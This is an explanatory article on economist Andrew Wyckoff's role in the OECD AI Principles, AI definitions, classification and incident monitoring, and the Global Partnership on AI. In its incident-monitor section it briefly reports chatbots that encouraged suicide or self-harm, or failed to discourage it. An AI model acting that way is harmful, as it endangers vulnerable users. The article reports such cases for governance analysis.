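# Andrew Wyckoff on the OECD AI Principles and international AI governance

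## Wyckoff's career and the making of the OECD AI Principles

Andrew Wyckoff is an economist who directed science, technology and innovation policy at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) from July 2009 to July 2023. The OECD is a Paris-based body of 38 mostly wealthy countries that produces statistics, policy analysis and agreed standards. In May 2019 its members and six other countries adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on artificial intelligence. Staff from Wyckoff's directorate organised the work. Since September 2023 he has been a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he has written about global AI governance.

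Wyckoff came to AI governance through economic statistics and internet policy. According to his Brookings curriculum vitae, *Andrew W. Wyckoff*, he studied economics at the University of Vermont, worked at Brookings as a research assistant and programmer, and earned a master's degree in public policy at Harvard in 1985. He then joined the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions. In 1990 he moved to the OECD, where he ran a unit that built databases for comparing industries across countries. He returned to the Office in October 1994 to manage its programme on information technology and communications, which had 40 people and 13 studies under way. Soon after he returned, the Office became a target for elimination. He joined the effort to save it, helped plan for smaller budgets, and helped close it in 1995.

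He returned to Paris that November, which is why his biography on the OECD's AI site, *Andrew Wyckoff*, gives 1995 as the year he joined. Over the next thirteen years he worked on electronic commerce, ran the division for economic analysis and statistics, and then ran the one responsible for communications, cybersecurity, privacy and consumer policy. As director he had a staff of 200 and a yearly budget of 20 million euros. His directorate served six committees, and he represented the OECD in dealings with the G7 and G20 on science, technology and digital policy.

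### The OECD's way of making standards

The OECD cannot legislate, but its Council, on which the member governments sit, can adopt two main kinds of formal act. According to the notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Decisions bind every member that does not abstain, while Recommendations are not legally binding. A Recommendation is a political commitment, and the governments that sign up to it, known as adherents, are expected to do their best to carry it out. Countries outside the OECD may also adhere. Lawyers call such commitments soft law because no court can enforce them.

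A committee of government delegates negotiates a draft Recommendation and proposes it to the Council, while the secretariat (the permanent staff, including Wyckoff's directorate) does the research and convenes the meetings. The OECD had made digital policy this way for decades. It issued privacy guidelines in 1980 and has revised them several times since. The preamble to the 2019 AI text also lists earlier OECD standards on cryptography, public-sector information and digital security.

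Under Wyckoff, the directorate supplied this process with analysis from large projects that cut across OECD departments. The last of them, "Going Digital", ran in four two-year phases, starting with a broad assessment of digital change and narrowing to AI and data governance. His staff biography, Brookings' *Andrew Wyckoff*, lists the AI Principles among the project's products, along with Recommendations on broadband and on protecting children online and a 2022 declaration on government access to personal data held by companies. The G7 and G20 later based their own agreements on several of these texts. The AI Principles followed the same route, from analysis to committee draft to Council, and then to a wider group of governments.

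### From Takamatsu to the Council

The idea of an international text on AI came from Japan. In 2016 Japan hosted the digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced democracies, in Takamatsu and circulated a draft list of eight principles for AI research and development: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Makiko Yamada, the Japanese vice minister who had handled the discussion, recalled it at the UN's annual meeting on internet policy (Internet Governance Forum, *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). She thought the list was "not bad for the first trial" and said Japan wanted a shared instrument because AI systems would have a much larger impact once networks connected them to each other.

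Japan then encouraged the OECD to take up the subject and supported its work. The secretariat held a foresight forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in Paris in 2017 that drew more than 300 experts and policymakers. Karine Perset, who worked on AI policy in the secretariat, told the Internet Governance Forum that these events produced fairly broad agreement that high-level principles were needed. In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to set up an expert group to scope the principles. The group was known as AIGO, an acronym the OECD has since reused for a permanent working party.

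The expert group had more than 50 members. It was chaired by Wonki Min, a vice minister in South Korea's science ministry who also chaired the committee. The OECD's list of participants includes officials and academics from 23 countries, including non-members such as Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The group had two members from Russia and none from China. Microsoft and IBM represented business, two trade union bodies represented labour, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, represented civil society. Jack Clark of OpenAI, Verity Harding of DeepMind, and researchers from MIT and Harvard took part as invited experts. One subgroup worked on what AI is, and another on the stages of an AI system's life.

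The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. MIT hosted one meeting, and the last took place at the World Government Summit in Dubai. The experts produced a document of proposals, which government delegates on the committee turned into a draft Recommendation. The delegates consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Ministers sitting as the OECD Council adopted it on 22 May, a year after the committee had commissioned the experts. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first signatories: the 36 OECD members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

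### What the governments agreed

The Recommendation has ten parts. Five are principles based on values, which apply to everyone with a stake in AI and above all to those who develop, deploy or operate it:

- AI should benefit people and the planet, which includes reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
- Those who build and run AI should respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values, fairness and privacy, and should provide safeguards such as a way for humans to intervene.
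- People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom its output harms should have enough information to challenge it.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives, under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use.
- Organisations and individuals should answer for the proper functioning of the systems they develop, deploy or operate.

The other five are recommendations to governments:

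- Invest in AI research and development, and encourage private investment.
- Foster the data, computing power and networks that AI depends on, with safe ways of sharing data.
- Make room for controlled testing of new systems, and adapt existing rules where they fit AI badly.
- Give people the skills to use AI, and support workers whom it displaces.
- Cooperate across borders, including on technical standards and on comparable measurements.

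Four of Japan's eight terms (transparency, security, safety and accountability) appear in the headings of the 2019 OECD Principles. Privacy and human control appear only in the body of the text. None of the eight terms corresponded to the aim of inclusive growth or to the second half of the Principles, which covers what governments should do.

The Principles are loosely worded. Developers are expected to provide information that is "appropriate to the context", and governments "should consider" public investment. Qualifiers like these probably helped 42 governments agree within a year, but they also let each government decide how much it had to do.

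### Who deserves the credit

Wyckoff's personal contribution is hard to determine. The expert group's list of participants includes neither him nor any other OECD staff. Audrey Plonk, who headed the digital economy policy division in his directorate, told the Internet Governance Forum that her division had developed the Principles. Korea can also claim credit because it chaired both the committee and the expert group, as its vice minister pointed out at an event two years after adoption, which the OECD (2021) summarised. Japan made the first proposal and supported the later work. The experts wrote the proposals, and the government delegates settled the text.

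Wyckoff therefore deserves the credit due to the head of a department. He led the staff who did the preparatory work and ran the process, built the Going Digital project around it, and represented the OECD in the G7, where the idea had started, and in the G20, where it went next. Japan evidently valued this work, and in 2023 it awarded him the Order of the Rising Sun for promoting digital economy policy and other Japanese policies through the OECD. There is no evidence that he drafted particular principles. His public statements from 2018 to 2020, when governments were negotiating and launching the text, are also hard to find. In his fullest account, The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* from about 2022, he traces the Principles to the G7 meeting in Japan and speaks throughout of what "we" did, meaning the OECD.

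### The G20 and the count of adherents

The Principles spread beyond the OECD within weeks. Japan then held the presidency of the G20, a group of the largest advanced and emerging economies. The group's trade and digital ministers endorsed the Principles on 9 June 2019, according to Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). At the Osaka summit later that month, G20 leaders welcomed the G20 AI Principles, which were taken from the OECD's. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who had led the G20 talks, corrected Perset when she called the two sets similar, saying they were "identical".

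China and Russia belong to the G20 but have never adhered to the OECD Recommendation. Their assent at Osaka gave the same language the backing of the main powers outside the Western alliances, and Wyckoff cited it in The Innovator as a sign of the Principles' reach. But it is weak evidence of agreement on substance. Five months after Washington and Beijing accepted the same words at Osaka, the American official Robert Strayer praised the Principles at the Internet Governance Forum as an expression of the shared values of democracies. In the same speech he accused authoritarian governments of using facial recognition to pick out people for detention, and spoke of more than a million people in camps in China.

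Adherence to the Recommendation itself has grown slowly, and the published figures can confuse:

- In May 2019 there were 42 adherents: 36 members and six other countries.
- By July 2021 there were 46. Colombia and Costa Rica had by then joined the OECD, which made 38 members, and the eight others were Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine.
- In May 2024 the OECD (2024) announced 47, now counting the European Union.
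- In June 2025 Saudi Arabia adhered. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) puts it among ten adherents from outside the membership, which implies a total of 48.

The OECD's overview page still gave 47 in August 2026. Wyckoff's interview implies 44 (36 members and eight others), which seems to combine the old membership with the newer list of non-members. Two other figures refer to different things. The "over 50" in the OECD's 2024 implementation report refers to national strategies and similar government-wide initiatives. According to the OECD, 46 is the number of members since February 2026 in the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that combined its work with the OECD's in July 2024 but has its own membership.

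Ministers amended the Principles on 3 May 2024, ten months after Wyckoff retired. They did so mainly because of the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The new text covers disinformation and deliberate misuse, and calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. It also places more emphasis on environmental sustainability and cooperation between jurisdictions. The ten-part structure did not change.

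### Whether principles without force change anything

Nobody can take a government or a company to court for ignoring the OECD AI Principles. *AI Watch*, the law firm White & Case's tracker of AI regulation, covers the OECD and uses the verb "encourage" to describe the Recommendation's effect on states. A sceptic can fairly ask what a government has given up by signing.

Wyckoff told The Innovator that the Principles "set lines on the road" before national laws had taken shape, so that governments would differ less and aim at common objectives. He said each country's policy would inevitably have its own orientation, but he hoped the different national rules would be interoperable, or able to work together.

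In May 2019 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, welcomed the Principles as a fit with "flexible, light touch policy environments", according to Next TV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles*. Two years later Roberto Viola of the European Commission credited them with a key role in shaping the EU's proposed AI Act and, at an event summarised by the OECD, argued that governments should now start writing rules. The Principles gave the US and the EU a common reference but did not bring them closer on how much to regulate, which a text compatible with both positions was unlikely to do.

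The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding alternative, a treaty on AI, for signature in September 2024. In a report for the Council's parliamentary assembly, *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, Karamanli (2026) was still urging states to sign and ratify the treaty so that it could enter into force. The OECD's soft law was much faster, which counts in Wyckoff's favour if early agreement is what matters.

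The best evidence of the Principles' effects comes from the OECD itself. Its five-year implementation report (OECD, 2024) found that 41 of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were preparing one, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. Adherents and the EU had reported about 850 policy initiatives. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye had drawn on the Principles in their strategies, and Israel and the United Kingdom had reflected them in guidance for regulators and industry. The EU and the Council of Europe had both adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system.

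These figures need some caution because governments report their own initiatives, and many would have written an AI strategy in those years with or without the OECD. The cases of direct borrowing are better evidence of influence, but they show what governments wrote, not how AI systems behaved afterwards. Parts of the report also draw on a questionnaire that got few responses to some questions. Seventeen governments ranked the opportunities of advanced AI, and seven ranked the risks.

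Most adherents told the OECD that they had benefited from signing up, chiefly through guidance for their own policy and closer alignment with other countries. Their main complaint was that such general language was hard to turn into practical measures, and some also lacked the expertise or the money. Several agreed with much of the sceptic's point, saying that principles alone might not be enough against the risks of AI and that regulation was also needed.

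Costa Rica, one of the six non-member countries that signed in 2019, illustrates the first difficulty. At a forum in June 2025, Marlon Avalos of its science ministry said that his country was stable, skilled and well connected but had still struggled to turn the Principles into policy when it wrote its national strategy, so others were bound to struggle too, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI an Oecd Toolkit* (2025). Costa Rica therefore started work with the OECD on a toolkit that lets governments assess their own position and look up what comparable countries have done. The OECD has also begun to score countries in its *AI Index*, which follows the five recommendations to governments and so far covers only OECD members. The index does not track the other five principles, which are addressed to the people who build and run AI.

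## Turning the Principles into definitions, tools and data

The Principles gave governments common aims, but no test for what counts as an AI system, no way to sort trivial systems from dangerous ones, and no figures on how often AI caused harm. Wyckoff's directorate worked on these gaps after 2019. He told The Innovator that a shared way of describing AI systems could be "a bridge for interoperability between policies". He also wanted governments to fit their rules to harms that had occurred, which required a record of those harms.

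He had spent much of his earlier career on problems of this kind. According to his Brookings curriculum vitae, in the early 1980s he helped build a database that tracked individual businesses over time, and used it to compare how many jobs small and large firms created. At the Office of Technology Assessment he worked on a report about gaps in the US statistical system. In the early 1990s his OECD unit built industry databases that included the first common-format tables of purchases and sales between industries, as well as figures on business research and bilateral trade. From 2011 to 2013, while he was a director, he co-chaired an American panel on new indicators for science, technology and innovation. Countries can compare statistics like these, or statistics on AI, only if they first agree on what they are counting.

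### The OECD.AI Policy Observatory

In February 2020, the OECD opened its AI Policy Observatory, a public website for AI policies, data and tools. It did so in Paris at the first meeting of a new advisory body, the OECD Network of Experts on AI. GoodAI, a Prague company that took part, counted 67 representatives from governments, technology companies, universities, trade unions and international bodies such as UNESCO and the World Bank. The network was to work on a classification of AI systems, data on AI trends, and ways to put trustworthy AI into practice.

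By March 2022, the site had sections on the Principles, trends and data, policy areas and individual countries, plus a blog by the experts, according to *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI*, Wyckoff's (2022) slides for a roundtable that month. A permanent Working Party on AI Governance oversaw the work. It was supported by one expert group on classification and risk, another on tools and accountability, and a task force on computing power. The Global Partnership on AI had its own expert groups.

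As of 2026, the Observatory's policy database draws on more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, according to the OECD. Users can filter it by sector, by starting year and by whether a measure is binding. A separate catalogue, which Wyckoff presented in 2022, collects tools and metrics for building and checking trustworthy systems. The site also hosts an incident monitor and the reports that AI developers submit under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The policy toolkit that Costa Rica helped start followed in June 2026, according to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page.

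The OECD.AI Index, which the OECD introduced in February 2026, is closest to Wyckoff's older statistical work. Its technical paper (OECD, 2026) describes 28 indicators. To combine them into one score, OECD statisticians had to estimate missing values, put the indicators on a common scale and weight them. A country's score therefore depends on these choices as well as on its policies. On newer subjects there is often nothing to score. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), on systems that carry out tasks with some independence, relies on interviews with organisations that build or use them.

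### What counts as an AI system

The 2019 Recommendation defined an AI system as a machine-based system that works towards objectives set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. It added that such systems have different levels of autonomy. The definition named no technique, so it covered both programs that follow hand-written rules and those that learn from data.

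The OECD adopted a revised definition on 8 November 2023, according to CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*. Wyckoff had retired in July. He had told The Innovator that his staff were refining the definition, but his successors completed the revision. It changed five parts of the text:

| Part | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
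| Input | not mentioned | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations or decisions | the same, plus "content" |
| Surroundings | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Differences between systems | autonomy | autonomy and "adaptiveness after deployment" |

The most important change concerns objectives. In explaining the update, the OECD pointed out that a large language model such as ChatGPT acquires its aims partly by imitating human text and partly from people's ratings of its answers, rather than having them programmed directly. Similarly, a self-driving car follows traffic rules without representing their purpose, which is to protect lives. Under the 2019 wording, a developer could have argued that a system with learned objectives fell outside the definition.

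The new phrase about input describes what happens when a system runs. An image recogniser, for example, passes a picture's pixels through its network and computes a label. The OECD added the word "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, although it regarded text and images as technically covered already. It replaced "real" with "physical" because a virtual environment also receives actions and returns signals. Adaptiveness refers to systems that keep changing in use, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its owner.

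The EU was negotiating its AI Act at the time. *OECD's Revised AI Definition*, a news report from the period, says that the negotiators stopped discussing the definition until the OECD had finished. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 uses nearly the same words, though it says only that a system "may" adapt after deployment. The Council of Europe also used the OECD's definition in its AI treaty. This is the clearest way that a non-binding OECD text has entered binding law.

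The United States had borrowed the OECD's definition earlier. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, quotes a definition that American policymakers adopted in 2020, which matches the main sentence of the OECD's 2019 text. A law that copies a definition does not change when the OECD revises the original, so the American text of 2020 and the European text of 2024 use different versions. The two versions still overlap heavily, which helps a company work out whether both sets of rules cover its product, but the overlap does not align what those rules require.

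### Film recommendations and criminal sentences

A definition this broad covers both a program that suggests films and one that advises a judge on sentencing. Wyckoff used these examples in The Innovator to explain that the OECD also needed a classification because governments should not treat the two alike. The OECD's framework, which his directorate completed in 2022, describes a system along five dimensions. His slides list what belongs under each dimension, and the two programs can be compared on each.

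"People and planet" covers who uses a system, whom it affects, whether those people can opt out or seek redress, and what it may do to their rights, their well-being and the environment. A viewer who receives film recommendations is both the user and the person affected, and can ignore a bad one. A judge uses a sentencing tool, but the consequences fall on the defendant, who cannot opt out and may lose years of liberty.

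"Economic context" covers the industry, the business function, the scale of use and whether the system performs a critical function. Film recommendation is a commercial service with perhaps millions of customers. Sentencing involves fewer people but is a core function of the state.

"Data and input" covers where the data came from, how it was collected, its quality, and whether it identifies individuals. Both systems use personal data. Viewing habits change from week to week, and errors in that data do little harm. Criminal records may reflect where the police chose to patrol as well as who broke the law, so a system that learns from them can repeat that bias in sentencing.

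The "AI model" dimension covers how developers built the system, whether from written rules, machine learning or both, and how it produces its results. The two systems might look identical on this dimension, since the same statistical method can predict a viewer's next choice and a defendant's chance of reoffending. A law that regulated only the method would miss the difference Wyckoff had in mind.

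"Task and output" covers what a system does, such as recognising or personalising, and how far it acts without a person. The film recommender ranks higher on autonomy than the sentencing tool, because it changes what viewers see with nobody checking, whereas a judge can reject the tool's advice. More autonomy does not always mean more danger, so a regulator has to read the dimensions together.

The framework describes systems but does not rate their risk. Wyckoff presented a method for assessing risk as the next step. At each stage of a system's life, those responsible would define the relevant principles and the people concerned, assess the risks, reduce them in proportion to their likelihood and impact, monitor the results, and have them verified. He warned in his slides that many small risks can add up to a large one. This complicates the film recommender example, because a slight slant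 in its suggestions would matter little to one viewer but could matter across a whole population.

### An incident tracker built on the news

Wyckoff also announced a "Global AI Incidents Tracker", which would gather cases from published news worldwide in real time. It was meant to show which types of AI system caused harm in practice, so that governments could adjust their policies to the risk. The OECD released a trial version in 2023 and now calls it the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, or AIM. Its filters follow the classification framework. In its launch announcement, the OECD said the cases that reach the media were "only the tip of the iceberg".

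The monitor covers incidents and hazards. An incident is an event in which an AI system has contributed to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD published these definitions in May 2024 and introduced the current method that November, both after Wyckoff had left.

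OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor builds its database from news articles. Event Registry, a commercial service, scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD analyses about 1,000 AI-related events daily. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and if most of them receive a different label from the event, the event takes that label. Another model writes a summary from three leading articles and compares it with the ten most similar entries to catch duplicates. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to enter the database as a separate case. The OECD does not verify the news reports.

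OECD's *AIM* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, with entries up to 10 November 2026. The OECD site had listed about 18,489 when the newest entry was from 19 October, which implies roughly 20 additions a day. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326. The AI Incident Database, an older collection whose human editors review each submission, recorded 362 incidents in all of 2025.

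The rising count does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses the OECD's chart to explain that a monthly total can rise because journalists report more cases, more people use AI, or each use does more harm. The total alone cannot separate these causes. The monitor's developers took a step towards separating them in a conference presentation, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), by dividing incidents by all the AI-related events they detected. The number of incidents had risen, but the rate was stable. The monitor's page now says that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. Neither ratio measures harm per use, however, because the amount of AI news is a poor guide to how much people use AI.

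The entries also vary greatly in seriousness. The monitor's incidents for November 2026 included a British fraudster's use of ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid, and the deletion of a law professor's lecture notes, which were later recovered. Its hazards included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components and a forecast that Germany might lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. Anyone who cites the full total as a number of harms is therefore including policy disputes and predictions.

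The number of people an entry represents also varies widely. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, representing two cases. The twelve entries they found for 2025 represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases, mainly because some entries were about whole groups of users.

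News coverage distorts the picture in other ways. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases built on news reports over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 cases involving children, taken from the OECD's monitor and two other collections, warns that sudden, alarming events make the news while slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event to report. The OECD's software works in many languages, which should reduce the bias towards English, but it cannot find harms that journalists have not covered.

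The monitor is more useful for following the kinds of harm that attract attention. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the cases into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks which gained or lost coverage relative to the others. Legislators can also use the monitor to find concrete examples of a problem. Both uses come close to what Wyckoff wanted, but his larger aim was to know which types of system most often cause harm, and that requires figures on how widely each type is used.

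Better reporting would help with the missing cases. Wyckoff's 2022 slides proposed a common reporting format, and the OECD published one with 29 criteria in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). The OECD is also developing a way for people to submit cases directly and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. The EU AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine those reports or publish them.

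News is a particularly weak source on jobs. Ledford searched the OECD's monitor for American cases from January 2023 to August 2024 that affected workers, and found 600. The monitor classed 35% of them as future threats, compared with 25% of the whole database, and the share reached 70% in arts and entertainment. Much of the material was therefore about feared effects on work, and measuring the actual effects requires surveys and employment statistics.

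### AI, jobs and the firms that use it

Wyckoff discussed that evidence in the same interview with The Innovator. The interview is undated, but he mentions an OECD labour-market paper from January of the previous year, 2021, and looks ahead to what was evidently the COP27 climate conference of November 2022. He was therefore speaking in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

Wyckoff said that evidence on AI adopted over the previous ten years did not show an overall decline in employment or wages in occupations exposed to it. But he expected AI to change what people do at work and how employers monitor them. He suggested that a monitoring system might record him as idle if he looked away from his screen to read a report.

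Wyckoff was also concerned that only about 7 to 10% of firms had adopted AI. He feared that the gap between a few advanced companies and the rest could add to inequality. He saw some hope in cloud services, which let small firms use AI without building an IT department.

His adoption figure was sound for its time but is now well out of date. OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published in December 2026, reports that adoption by firms rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, and that a third of individuals in OECD countries used generative AI in 2025. Wider use has not closed the gap between leading firms and laggards that worried him. A briefing that Brookings prepared in March 2026 for the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of closed dialogues that Wyckoff supports, cites OECD analysis showing that the leaders pulled further ahead in 2023 and 2024 while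 the laggards did little to catch up.

The evidence on employment in the Brookings briefing still broadly supported his view. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, about 90% of firms reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the past three years, though they expected effects in the next three. The Yale Budget Lab, which tracks the American labour market, found no sign that occupations' exposure to AI was systematically related to changes in employment.

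These findings do not show that Wyckoff's conclusion will hold. The executives in the survey used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average, and a stable total can hide losses among people starting their careers, the group in which the briefing expects tensions to be most visible. Wyckoff based his claim on the AI of the 2010s, which could do far less than today's systems. His statement is best read as an accurate summary of the research available in 2022, which the surveys of early 2026 extend by a few years at most.

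The adoption figures also show why he put so much weight on shared definitions. In the executive survey, around 70% of firms said they actively used AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in 2025. For February 2026, the US Census Bureau reported that 17.5% of businesses had used AI in any function during the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 the Bureau had asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, so its earlier and later figures measure different things. The briefing concludes that the safest inference from such numbers is that adoption is rising and is uneven across countries and firms.

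## Why the Global Partnership on AI struggled

Wyckoff's directorate at the OECD hosted the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a separate body that governments founded in 2020 to bring AI experts and officials together. Four years later, they merged it with the OECD's own AI work. In a September 2024 essay for Brookings, *A new institution for governing AI?*, Wyckoff drew lessons from GPAI's troubles for anyone hoping to found an international AI body, especially the United Nations. His main point was that building a working organisation takes much more than a good idea and political backing. He blamed GPAI's troubles on its structure, funding and mission.

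### A climate panel for AI

In June 2018 the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for an international study group on AI. The *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018) describes it as a future "global point of reference" for research results and good practice. That December they announced it as the International Panel on AI. According to *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020), they modelled it on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which helped establish a consensus on climate change and recommends responses. The mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published ranged from scientific advances to human rights and cultural diversity, and the panel was to carry out analysis that would "guide AI policy development".

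Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and France in 2019, as the list of summits in *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) confirms. Wyckoff dates each a year too early, but the error does not affect his argument. He explains that the plan suited both leaders because Canada had AI pioneers such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and a cluster of researchers in Montreal, and Macron wanted France to lead in AI and in world affairs.

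Every G7 government except the United States supported the plan for the panel. According to Wyckoff, Canada and France saw the panel as a check on the American free-market approach. White House officials feared that the panel would harm American technology companies, though it could not regulate them, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020). Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020) reported that they also worried it would conflict with the OECD's framework, which the United States had only recently endorsed.

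The United States changed its mind in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, by then the government's chief technology officer, told reporters that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's use of technology against civil liberties, according to the Associated Press article *US Joins International AI Panel*. Wyckoff adds that Washington wanted to shape the new body from the inside. It supported placing the secretariat at the OECD and suggested the OECD AI Principles as the body's foundation.

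Wyckoff also says that American membership led to the name change, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel. But Simonite reported in January 2020, while the United States was still refusing to join, that the panel had already been renamed the Global Partnership on AI. The new name may still have been a concession to persuade the United States to join.

GPAI began work in June 2020 with 15 founding members: the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, India, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore and Slovenia. By 2024 it had 29. Wyckoff considers this growth its clearest success, given how badly international cooperation was going elsewhere.

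### Who controlled the work

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat, but most of the substantive work took place elsewhere. The experts sat in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Two centres supported them, CEIMIA in Montreal and one in Paris at Inria, the French national computing research institute. Wyckoff says Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, and accepted the OECD as host because it was legally and administratively convenient. In his account, the two centres oversaw all the substantive work. Other member governments felt that GPAI was not theirs, and research bodies in other countries had no clear way to contribute.

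GPAI's written rules partly support his account. Its *Terms of Reference* (2022) limited the secretariat to administration, "not including any technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. But they also gave the members more power than he suggests. Officially, the centres provided only operational and administrative help. A council of all the members approved projects, by a two-thirds vote if anyone objected, and the OECD had a standing invitation to join every working group. GPAI adopted this version in November 2022, so it may have been written to fix problems with an earlier arrangement.

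Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, give an account from the experts' side. Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, was one of the first GPAI experts. They too describe a process that most participants could not influence, but they place the problem in the steering committee, where representatives of governments and experts chose projects without explaining why. Even working group chairs had little say over resources, and a few participants received a disproportionate share of the money and speaking time. Backovsky and Bryson generally blame interference by national governments and do not single out Paris or Montreal. Their account supports Wyckoff's complaint that many participants lacked control, but it does not support his view of who had control.

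### The cost of a new body

A government that wanted to pay for GPAI's projects had to send the money to a centre backed by the Canadian or French government. Wyckoff calls such payments "nearly impossible". Governments can more easily pay an international organisation such as the OECD, but the OECD hosted only the secretariat. To attract members, GPAI's backers had also let governments expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. As a result, GPAI's income was uncertain, its staff changed often, and it lost its early momentum.

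Under GPAI's rules, members were expected to fund the secretariat in equal shares, but the payments were voluntary. None of this money went to the centres, and the experts worked without pay. GPAI (2024) put each member's contribution at 54,000 euros a year in its merger plan. If all 29 members paid, the secretariat received about 1.6 million euros a year. Canada and France's spending on their centres was separate.

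Wyckoff advises future founders to plan on at least 5 to 7 million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years, or 25 to 35 million in total. He gives no breakdown, so the figure is best read as an experienced manager's estimate.

Wyckoff's own directorate had 20 million euros a year for 200 staff, or 100,000 euros per employee with all other costs included. At that rate, and at about 1.10 dollars to the euro, his minimum would support 45 to 65 people. He concedes that even this is hard to raise. Either governments have to take the money from another programme, or a large technology company or rich country provides it and attaches conditions.

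### Policy advice or practical tools

Wyckoff thought confusion over GPAI's mission had perhaps done the most damage. The original mandate referred to guiding policy, so the experts expected to recommend policies. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy themselves, in bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. According to Wyckoff, the experts grew frustrated and produced little of use.

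The 2022 rules favored the governments by limiting GPAI to applying AI and implementing the Principles, rather than "developing high-level AI norms or policy". Backovsky and Bryson say that the Trump administration had demanded this clause, and that people originally took it to mean only that GPAI could not issue binding norms. But for at least three years, the steering committee took it to mean that experts could not study AI governance at all. This astonished outsiders, including some at the UN, who had thought governance was GPAI's main purpose. Under the same rules, projects were also supposed to help inform members' policy-making, so experts could reasonably have expected governments to welcome policy advice.

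In 2022 GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* made twelve recommendations to governments, including to consider either a formal framework for regulating AI or guidelines for industry. The experts mainly asked for a closer relationship with the member governments, and they asked those governments to adopt projects from the next year's plan. Their chair, Joanna Shields, wrote that GPAI needed to trust its experts and listen to them.

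Backovsky and Bryson's account helps explain the request. At the first two annual meetings, the experts sat in the audience and had no contact with the officials they were supposed to advise. Between meetings, they had to choose their own problems to work on. In Backovsky and Bryson's experience, other organisations bring in experts once they have a question, listen to them argue, and then write the conclusions themselves. Japan improved matters when it chaired the 2022 meeting in Tokyo.

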